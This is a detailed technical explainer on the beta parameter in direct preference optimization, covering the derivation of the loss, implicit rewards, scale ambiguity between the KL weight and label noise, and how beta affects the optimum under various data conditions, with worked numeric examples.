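# Beta in direct preference optimization: KL weight, inverse temperature and reward scale

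## The DPO loss and where beta enters it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the judgments and then run a reinforcement-learning algorithm against its scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

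The DPO loss has one main setting of its own, a positive number called beta (β). Most explanations describe beta as how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. A valid derivation supports this reading, but beta appears in a different place in the loss than in the objective the derivation starts from, which causes much of the confusion about it.

A training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In an example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred answer is "blue." and the rejected answer is "green." The arithmetic here uses the same pair with invented probabilities.

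### Log-ratios, margins and KL divergence

DPO uses two models, the policy $\pi_\theta$, which is being trained, and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which stays frozen. The reference is usually the fine-tuned model the policy starts from, so the two are identical at the first step.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. DPO uses these whole-answer sums, so a long answer can easily have a log-probability of minus several hundred nats.

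The log-ratio of an answer is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Suppose that partway through training the numbers look like this:

| | "blue." (preferred) | "green." (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −1.2 | −2.5 |
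| Log-probability, policy | −0.9 | −4.2 |
| Log-ratio | +0.3 | −1.7 |

Write $\ell_w$ for the log-ratio of the preferred answer and $\ell_l$ for that of the rejected one. The log-ratio margin, Δ, is the first minus the second:

$$\Delta = \ell_w - \ell_l$$

For the sky pair, Δ = 0.3 − (−1.7) = 2.0 nats. Beta has not appeared yet, so anyone can compute the log-ratios and Δ from the two models without knowing which beta the trainer used.

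The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average log-ratio over answers that the policy itself generates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Both it and Δ are computed from log-ratios, but Δ uses two answers from a dataset, while the KL divergence averages over everything the policy might write.

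### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, DPO needs a rule that connects the quality of answers to the choices of annotators. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

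where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives a coin flip. A difference of 0.2 gives 55%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The formula does fix the unit of reward, because a gap of 1 always means that the higher-reward answer has a 73% chance of being preferred.

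### From the KL penalty to the loss

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. Here beta is the KL coefficient, the price in reward of each nat of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. A learned reward model is accurate only near the text on which it was trained, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

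This objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines of algebra. The reward term and the KL term are both averages over answers from the policy, so for a single prompt they merge into the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the task into minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

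Now take the quantity $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. It is never negative, but its values over all answers do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, gives a genuine probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In terms of π\*, the expression to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the same identity on the original scale, where the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Any other policy therefore falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π\*.

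As a recipe this is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. What Rafailov and colleagues noticed is that one can run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels:

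$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w^* - \ell_l^*)\big)$$

where $\ell_w^*$ and $\ell_l^*$ are the log-ratios of the two answers when π\* is the policy.

The last step is to put the trainable policy in the place of π\* and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The negative log-likelihood of a pair is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

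The KL coefficient β appears unchanged in the DPO loss because the Bradley–Terry formula above fixes the unit of reward. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) writes the KL coefficient as λ and lets that unit vary. The beta in the loss is then a ratio of two scales, which the preference data cannot separate.

The derivation rests on three assumptions: the policy can represent any distribution, the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, and annotators choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Under these assumptions, and with enough comparisons, minimizing the DPO loss recovers the policy that RLHF would have found with the true reward. A real network trained on a finite dataset may not reach that policy.

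### The implicit reward

An answer's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio, and the reward margin is beta times the log-ratio margin, or βΔ. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also separates these quantities, defining the log-ratio and its pairwise difference before introducing a coefficient that "maps policy log ratios to implicit reward units".

With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards in the sky example are 0.03 for "blue." and −0.17 for "green.", so the reward margin is 0.2. The sigmoid of 0.2 is 0.55, so the policy, read as a reward model, predicts that an annotator would choose "blue." 55% of the time. The loss on this pair is −log 0.55, or about 0.598. At the start of training, when Δ = 0, the prediction was 50% and the loss was log 2, or about 0.693.

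The Bradley–Terry model determines rewards only up to an amount that depends on the prompt, and the same is true of DPO's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an amount, and prove that equivalent rewards give the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that for any positive beta, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), so fixing beta does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Because preferences leave the prompt-dependent amount undetermined, an implicit reward of 0.03 has no meaning alone, and comparing it with the implicit reward of an answer to another prompt requires an extra assumption.

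Every policy, trained or untrained, is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective for its own implicit reward. This is an identity and doesn't guarantee that the policy is good. *Pareto Rankings*, which trains on rankings with the same kind of score, notes that the implicit reward changes whenever the policy does, so the identity does not show that training maximizes any fixed reward.

The implementation that Rafailov and colleagues print uses beta in two lines. One multiplies Δ by beta inside the log-sigmoid, and the other multiplies each answer's log-ratio by beta to produce the rewards returned for monitoring. The variables `pi_logratios` and `ref_logratios` each hold the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's under one model, so they are not log-ratios in the sense used here. For the sky pair they are 3.3 and 1.3, and their difference is again Δ = 2.0.

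### A temperature in the policy, an inverse temperature in the loss

In the formula for π\*, beta divides the reward, so it acts as a temperature, by analogy with statistical physics, where high temperatures spread probability evenly over states and low ones concentrate it on the states of lowest energy. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes how beta affects the optimal policy. A small beta makes $e^{r/\beta}$ sharp, so the policy moves far from the reference model and concentrates on high-reward answers, which reduces diversity and increases the risk of exploiting flaws in the reward. A large beta flattens the exponential and keeps the policy near the reference model, but the reward improves less.

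In the DPO loss, beta multiplies the log-ratio margin, so it acts as an inverse temperature. For a given nonzero margin, a larger beta moves the predicted preference probability closer to 0 or 1.

A larger beta, then, goes with a milder policy in one formula and a sharper preference in the other. There is no contradiction, because both formulas contain the same equation:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\Delta$$

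Maximizing the RLHF objective for given rewards produces a policy with Δ = (reward difference)/β. The DPO loss takes a policy and multiplies its Δ by β to recover the reward difference, which determines the predicted choice.

If the true reward difference in the sky pair is 0.2, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has Δ = 2.0, which multiplies the reference model's odds of "blue." over "green." by about 7.4. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy has Δ = 0.4, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. β also changes the predicted preference for a fixed policy. For the policy in the table, which has Δ = 2.0, the probability in the loss that "blue." is preferred to "green." is 55% at β = 0.1 and 73% at β = 0.5.

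### The loss has no KL term

The DPO loss has no separate penalty term multiplied by β. RLHF implementations typically subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward of each answer the policy generates, which penalizes divergence in whatever the policy generates. DPO generates no answers during training. It evaluates two answers under two models, and the four log-probabilities enter the loss only through Δ. Kruzhilov cites a 2024 comparison by Xu and colleagues for the same contrast. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, has an explicit KL penalty that developers can tune, while DPO controls deviation only through the preference likelihood and its coefficient.

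Two policies can have the same DPO loss but different KL divergences from the reference model. Suppose a second policy gives "blue." a log-probability of −2.2 and "green." one of −5.5. The log-ratios are −1.0 and −3.0, so Δ is still 2.0, and the loss is still 0.598 at β = 0.1. But this policy produces "blue." only 11% of the time, compared with 30% for the reference model and 41% for the first policy, and other answers have become more likely. If those other answers keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.06 nats for the first policy and 0.20 for the second. The second policy's pattern is common in practice, and Lambert describes DPO runs in which the probabilities of both answers fall, with the rejected one falling further.

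The loss also sets no upper limit on Δ for a single labelled pair. It keeps falling towards zero as Δ grows, but more and more slowly once βΔ is well above zero. In the derivation, disagreement among annotators keeps Δ finite. If 55% of them prefer "blue.", a policy that predicts 90% is penalised on the other 45% of labels. Many preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so the limit on Δ has to come from similar pairs with conflicting labels or from stopping training.

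Beta is the weight on the KL penalty in DPO. Even at the exact optimum, the policy's KL distance from the reference model also depends on how large the reward differences are, so Lambert overstates beta's role in writing that it explicitly sets this distance.

### How papers and manuals describe beta

Rafailov and colleagues describe beta by its role in the objective, as a parameter "controlling the deviation from the base reference policy". In a code comment, they call it a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". They used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts.

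Several manuals describe a higher beta as keeping the model closer to its earlier behaviour, and two of them also describe beta as the strength of the preference. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, *Direct preference optimization*, gives a range of 0 to 2 for beta and explains that a high value favours the model's previous behaviour while a low one favours the new preferences. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* gives both descriptions in one line, where beta "controls preference strength (higher = more conservative)". Hugging Face's page gives them separately. It describes beta as the strength of the preference signal next to the loss formula, and states in the list of settings that a higher beta means less deviation from the reference model.

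Other sources describe beta's effect in the opposite direction. The documentation for EasyDeL, another training library, calls beta a temperature that controls deviation from the reference model, but says higher values make training focus more on matching preferences. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper that assigns each pair its own beta, associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with tighter anchoring to the reference model, the reverse of OpenAI's advice. This is partly right for a single training step, since beta also multiplies the gradient, but it is backwards as a description of the optimum that training would reach.

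Cerebras, Microsoft and an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* all call beta the temperature parameter of the DPO loss, typically between 0.1 and 0.5. Strictly, beta is a temperature in π\* and an inverse temperature in the loss. Cerebras and the older TRL page add that "we ignore the reference model as beta -> 0". That is nearly right for the RLHF objective, because the penalty vanishes and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers among those the reference model can produce. It is misleading for the loss, because at β = 0 the sigmoid's input is zero and the loss is log 2 for every policy.

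## What a change of beta alters, depending on what is held fixed

Doubling beta can double the implicit rewards without changing the policy, or halve the log-ratio margins without changing the rewards. The result depends on what is held fixed: the policy, the frequencies with which annotators choose each answer, or only the labels in a finite dataset. The usual derivation of the loss sets a second scale to 1 and then omits it from the notation. Restoring that scale makes these cases easier to compare.

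### Beta as a ratio of two scales

Write λ for the KL coefficient in the RLHF objective, so that the letter β is free for the number in the DPO loss. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\lambda}$, and at that optimum

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \lambda\Delta$$

The Bradley–Terry model has a scale of its own. Suppose an annotator judges each answer by its reward plus a random error and picks the answer that comes out higher. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with scale s, the probability of choosing $y_w$ is

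$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{s}\right)$$

The label-noise scale s sets how large a reward difference must be for annotators to choose consistently. Annotators choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the difference is s, compared with a difference of 1 in the usual model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a more general model of noisy rewards, and lists s = 1 among the required assumptions.

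Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{\lambda}{s}\,\Delta\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{s}$$

Kruzhilov derives this ratio. The errors don't have to be logistic, since s appears in the same place when Kruzhilov assumes Gaussian errors, which lead to the Thurstone preference model.

The loss depends on λ and s only through their ratio, so preference data cannot determine them separately. In the sky example, annotators chose "blue." over "green." 55% of the time, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 had Δ = 2.0. Each row below fits those facts equally well.

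| KL coefficient λ | Label-noise scale s | Reward difference | β | Preference for "blue." | Optimal Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 55% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 55% | 2.0 |

Multiplying the reward r, λ and s by the same positive constant has no observable effect, because the policy depends on r/λ and the preferences depend on r/s, so the constant cancels from both. Collecting more comparisons or inspecting the trained policy therefore cannot reveal the constant. Kruzhilov concludes that a beta sweep cannot by itself distinguish a change in annotator noise from a change in the units of the reward or the KL penalty.

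Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, but not if one is a multiple of the other. This is correct when s is fixed at 1, because doubling a reward difference from 1 to 2 raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. If s also doubles, the prediction stays at 73%.

Setting s = 1 chooses a unit, which causes no problems while the reward is used only in these formulas. But it affects how to interpret beta as a penalty. A beta of 0.1 penalizes each nat of divergence by 0.1 label-noise scales, and how much quality that represents depends on how finely annotators discriminate between responses.

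Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) face the same ambiguity in *The Missing Coefficients*, where they infer the weight a user gives to each of several reward dimensions from that user's pairwise choices. Their model includes a temperature that governs how sharply the user chooses. Doubling the temperature and all the weights would leave every choice probability the same, so they require the weights to add up to 1.

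### What further data would settle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated labels on the same pair give an estimate of the reward difference divided by s. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer one answer, the estimate is the log-odds, ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, with a standard error of about 0.23. Few datasets allow this calculation. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority either use a single rater or publish only the aggregated verdict.

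Separating r from s requires a measurement in some outside unit. Suppose annotators also score each answer on a ten-point scale, and when 75% of them prefer the same answer in a pair, the two scores differ by 3.3 points on average. Then s is about 3 points. A developer who is willing to give up 0.3 points of quality to reduce divergence by one nat has λ = 0.3 and should set β = λ/s = 0.1. The developer has to choose λ, because it expresses how much quality they are willing to trade and can't be estimated from a dataset.

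Both calculations assume that a single s applies to every pair and that annotators respond only to the reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines annotators whose attention to the reward varies and who otherwise fall back on default habits. It shows that some reward can reproduce the observed log-odds if and only if they add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C, which means annotators choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no reward fits, whatever the value of s. Uneven attention generally produces such failures.

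Choices can also pass this test when labelers have a consistent habit of choosing concise answers or answers in a familiar format, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model then counts the habit as reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that reward, attention and defaults are observationally equivalent without further restrictions on them. Repeated labels therefore measure r/s only to the extent that reward alone drives the choices.

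### The same policy with a different beta

Take a trained policy and change only the beta that converts its log-ratios into rewards, as happens when someone scores a saved checkpoint with a new setting. The log-probabilities stay the same, and so do Δ and the realized KL. The policy generates exactly the same text. For a pair with Δ = 20 nats, the quantities that contain beta are:

| β | Reward margin βΔ | Modelled preference | Loss |
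|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

A margin of 20 nats is not extreme. When Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, the median margin on held-out pairs ranged from about 10 to 88 nats, depending on beta.

Here beta acts only as an inverse temperature. In the first row of the table, annotators barely lean towards one answer, while in the last row only one in 22,000 would dissent. In every row, the order of answers by implicit reward is the same, and the policy ranks the same share of pairs correctly when used as a reward model.

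When the policy is held fixed, reading beta as a KL weight adds no information, because a policy is optimal for its own implicit reward at every beta. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies both the implicit reward and the KL penalty by five, so the same policy still maximizes the objective. Nobody can therefore work out from a released checkpoint alone which beta its developers used.

Annotators' choices can contradict one of the rows, though. If 75% of annotators choose the preferred answer in pairs with Δ near 20, the policy's predictions match their choices when Δ is multiplied by 1.10/20, or 0.055. This factor may differ from the beta used in training, and switching to it after training does not move the policy closer to the reference model.

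### Label frequencies fixed and the policy at its optimum

Now let the policy respond. Suppose annotators prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability p, and the dataset contains enough labels on the pair to show this. Some of the labels favour $y_w$ and the rest favour $y_l$, so the average loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Its derivative with respect to Δ is $\beta\,(\sigma(\beta\Delta)-p)$, which is zero when the modelled preference equals p. Solving for the margin gives

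$$\beta\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side does not contain beta. A policy that can take any value of Δ therefore ends with the same reward margin at every beta, and Δ shrinks in proportion as beta grows. Chen and colleagues state the result in terms of the policy's odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

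Consider a prompt with only two possible answers, a reference model that gives each of them probability one half, and p = 0.75.

| β | Reward margin βΔ | Δ (nats) | Policy's probability of the preferred answer | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 10.99 | 0.99998 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

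At β = 1, the policy's odds match the annotators' odds of 3 to 1. Lowering β makes the policy's odds more lopsided, and raising it brings them closer to even. At the common default of 0.1, the policy favours the majority answer by 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then almost ln 2, the largest value possible with two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy.

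The manuals that describe a higher beta as keeping the model closer to its starting point are right about this situation, and not only for two answers. Let u = r/s be the reward in units of label noise and let t = 1/β. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{tu}$, and its KL divergence from the reference model is $t\,\mathbb{E}[u]-\log Z$, where Z is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{tu}$ over all answers. Differentiating with respect to t gives

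$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dt} = t\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

with the variance taken over answers from the policy. A variance is never negative, so the KL divergence falls whenever beta rises, unless all the answers have the same reward.

The labels affect the size of the KL divergence as much as beta does. In the two-answer example at β = 1, the divergence is 0.005 nats if 55% of annotators agree, 0.13 if 75% agree and 0.49 if 95% agree. Agreement of 90% with β = 1 produces exactly the same policy as agreement of 75% with β = 0.5. The same beta should therefore put the optimum much further from the reference model on a dataset of obvious choices than on a dataset of close calls.

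This result depends on several conditions, one of which is that the comparisons cover every answer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, of which annotators compare only two. The data then determine only the ratio between those two answers' probabilities. With a uniform reference model, p = 0.75 and β = 0.5, that ratio must be 9 to 1, but the two answers together can have any share of the total probability. All such policies have the same DPO loss, but their KL divergences from the reference range from 0.23 nats to nearly 1.10. A language model has vastly more possible answers than any dataset compares, so the realized KL depends in large part on how training generalizes.

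Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with a fitted Bradley–Terry reward have the same optimal policy even when the true preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the best-fitting reward exists. When they do violate it, the fitted reward is a compromise between inconsistent log-odds, but it still does not depend on beta, because an unrestricted policy can express any reward at any beta.

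Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the equivalence for a different reason. The optimal policy's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, the sum can stay negative, so the optimal policy still ranks that answer first. For example, if the reference odds are 20 to 1 against the preferred answer and p = 0.75, the odds at β = 0.5 improve only to 20 to 9 against, and β must drop below about 0.37 before the policy favours the preferred answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases.

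That conclusion does not hold when the data contain the true label frequencies. The substitution that produces the DPO loss does not use the sign of the policy's log-odds, and the average loss above is minimized by the same policy that RLHF would choose. Yang and colleagues describe that policy as the right trade-off for RLHF. Their example does show that a low DPO loss does not mean the policy generates the preferred answer more often than the rejected one. Their argument is stronger when all the labels on a pair agree, because DPO then raises Δ without limit while RLHF with a finite reward does not.

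Published models are far from this optimum. Chen and colleagues used the odds formula to calculate how often a perfectly trained policy would give the preferred answer the higher probability on the AlpacaFarm validation set, where several annotators had judged each pair. For the DPO-trained model Zephyr 7B, the ideal figure ranged from 90% to 100% over the values of beta they tried, but the actual figure was 42%. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the formula assumes training on the true preference frequencies for those same pairs and because whole-answer probabilities tend to be lower for longer answers. Correcting for length raised the model's figure to 54%, against an ideal of 86% to 100%.

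Kruzhilov's results are consistent with this. At the optimum, the product of beta and the mean held-out margin should be roughly constant across values of beta, but in these runs it was about 0.01 at β = 0.0005 and 3.7 at β = 0.3, partly because beta also changed the size of the training steps.

### One label per pair

When each pair has a single label, the preferred response wins 100% of the recorded comparisons, so the formula for the reward margin gives ln(1/0), which is infinite. If the model can fit all the training labels at once and keep widening the margins, the loss keeps falling and no policy with finite margins minimizes it. This is true whether β is 0.01 or 100.

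Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues centre their criticism of DPO on this argument. They begin with a pair of answers on which all annotators really do agree. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this certainty only with an infinite reward difference. The difference is still infinite after it is divided by the KL coefficient, so the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the coefficient is. The KL penalty has less effect as annotators come closer to unanimity.

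A small sample can make preferences look unanimous when they are not. Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer y to y′. A single label always gives an observed frequency of 100% for one of the answers, and three labels will all favour y 51% of the time. The policy that best fits a unanimous sample gives the other answer zero probability. With single labels, that excludes the answer most annotators prefer in one-fifth of the pairs.

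Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective. They rewrite RLHF and DPO, under the Bradley–Terry model, as maximizing the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. The objective rewards raising a win probability from 99% to 99.6% about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, because each adds about 1 to the log-odds. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1.

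RLHF uses the same labels, so its reward difference should also go to infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF often avoids this because practitioners regularize the reward model, which then underfits. If the reward model learns a difference of 3 when fitting the labels exactly would require an infinite one, the optimal policy has Δ = 3/λ. That is 30 nats at λ = 0.1 and 3 nats at λ = 1, so changing the KL coefficient changes the policy again. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks the protection that underfitting one provides.

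"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tests the argument on a toy problem with three possible answers and one adjustable parameter for each. The dataset held three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. Each method was trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, and the runs were repeated with ten random seeds. DPO put essentially all the probability on a at every regularization strength tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when regularization was stronger.

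In a further experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO also reduces to zero the probability of an answer that never wins, but the dataset they print compares only the other two answers. With that dataset, the DPO loss has no gradient with respect to the third answer's parameter, so the dataset is probably a misprint. The claim still follows from the main argument if the third answer has lost at least one comparison.

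The loss has no finite minimum here, so the realized KL depends on when training stops. If training stops as soon as the loss on a pair falls to 0.01, the reward margin is 4.6, so Δ is 460 nats at β = 0.01, 46 at β = 0.1 and 9.2 at β = 0.5. Under this stopping rule, a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the relation is different and also depends on the learning rate.

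Chen and colleagues answer that a single label should not be mistaken for a preference that everyone shares. If all annotators agree, the optimal ratio really is infinite. If only one annotator has labeled the pair, the true frequency is unknown and has to be estimated better, for example by collecting more labels. On this view the fault lies in the data, and the derivation of DPO still holds. That is little help to someone who has to train on existing datasets, which lack those extra labels.

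Conflicting labels on different pairs can help keep the optimum finite. For an unrestricted policy and a single prompt, a finite optimum exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. The toy dataset does not meet this condition because c never wins. If c had beaten a, the three comparisons would have formed a cycle, and the optimum would have been the reference model. Conflicting labels can have a similar effect across prompts. If a network treats four similar pairs alike and three of the labels favour one kind of answer, it fits a frequency of 75% and the reward margin settles at 1.10. A network with enough capacity and training time can instead learn each label separately, in which case the margins again have no finite optimum.

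A developer can also build the missing disagreement into the loss. A variant that Kruzhilov lists as conservative DPO, from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, treats each label as wrong with a chosen probability ε. The optimum is then finite, at βΔ = ln((1−ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the reward margin βΔ is 2.2, so Δ is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.4 nats at β = 0.5. Beta again controls Δ as it does with known label frequencies, except that the developer has assumed the frequency instead of measuring it.

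*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) extends the criticism to IPO. The IPO loss gives the log-ratio margin a finite target, which limits how far the odds between the two answers in a pair can move, but not how far each answer's probability can move from its value under the reference model. Both answers can lose most of their probability to text that is not in the dataset, so the IPO optimum is not unique and the KL penalty can fail there too. This is the coverage problem again, and IPO addresses only the separate problem of infinite margins.

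The argument about deterministic labels holds for the exact minimum, but it does not show how far a given training run will go. A table of three numbers trained for 18,000 steps can get much closer to its limit than a language model that sees each pair a few times. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fisch and colleagues that found DPO's implicit rewards drifting towards infinite size, often with policies that gave even the preferred answers almost no probability. With one label per pair, a large beta alone therefore does not guarantee an upper limit on the KL divergence, so the developer has to measure it.

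### A policy class that cannot express the reward

The calculations with known label frequencies allowed the policy to take any form. A network has a fixed set of parameters, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes the case where no setting of the parameters has the true reward as its implicit reward. DPO then finds the reward, among those the network can express, whose predicted preferences best match the true ones, with each pair weighted by the number of times it occurs in the dataset. The result therefore depends on which comparisons are in the dataset, even with unlimited and perfectly consistent labels.

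Their example has three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference model and a single parameter θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The implicit rewards are therefore βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant, so the first answer can gain only if the second loses. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Their true rewards differ by 1, and DPO fits this difference by setting βθ = 1. The second answer, the best of the three, then has an implicit reward of −1 and a lower probability than before training.

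Changing beta does not correct the error. The best fit is βθ = 1 at every beta, so a larger beta only reduces how far the policy moves in the wrong direction. The average reward is 2 for the reference model, and about 1.85 at β = 1 and 1.97 at β = 10 for the DPO policy. RLHF with the same single parameter would produce a negative θ, because that raises the average reward, and the best answer would gain probability. DPO would also produce a negative θ, with βθ at about −0.43, if the dataset contained equal numbers of all three comparisons.

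In this example, the same rewards can be expressed at every beta because a change in θ can offset any change in beta. For a neural network, this is only approximately true. Gopalan and colleagues show that the approximation improves as beta grows, since at a large beta small log-ratios are enough to express a given reward, and the network behaves almost linearly near its starting point. At a small beta, the best-fitting reward margins can change with beta even when the label frequencies stay constant.

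*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives an error bound in which the restriction to a policy class contributes beta times the KL divergence between the ideal optimal policy and the best policy in the class. This term does not shrink as the dataset grows, although a second term does. The factor of beta is not a reason to choose a small beta, because the ideal policy then lies further from the reference model and may be harder for the network to match.

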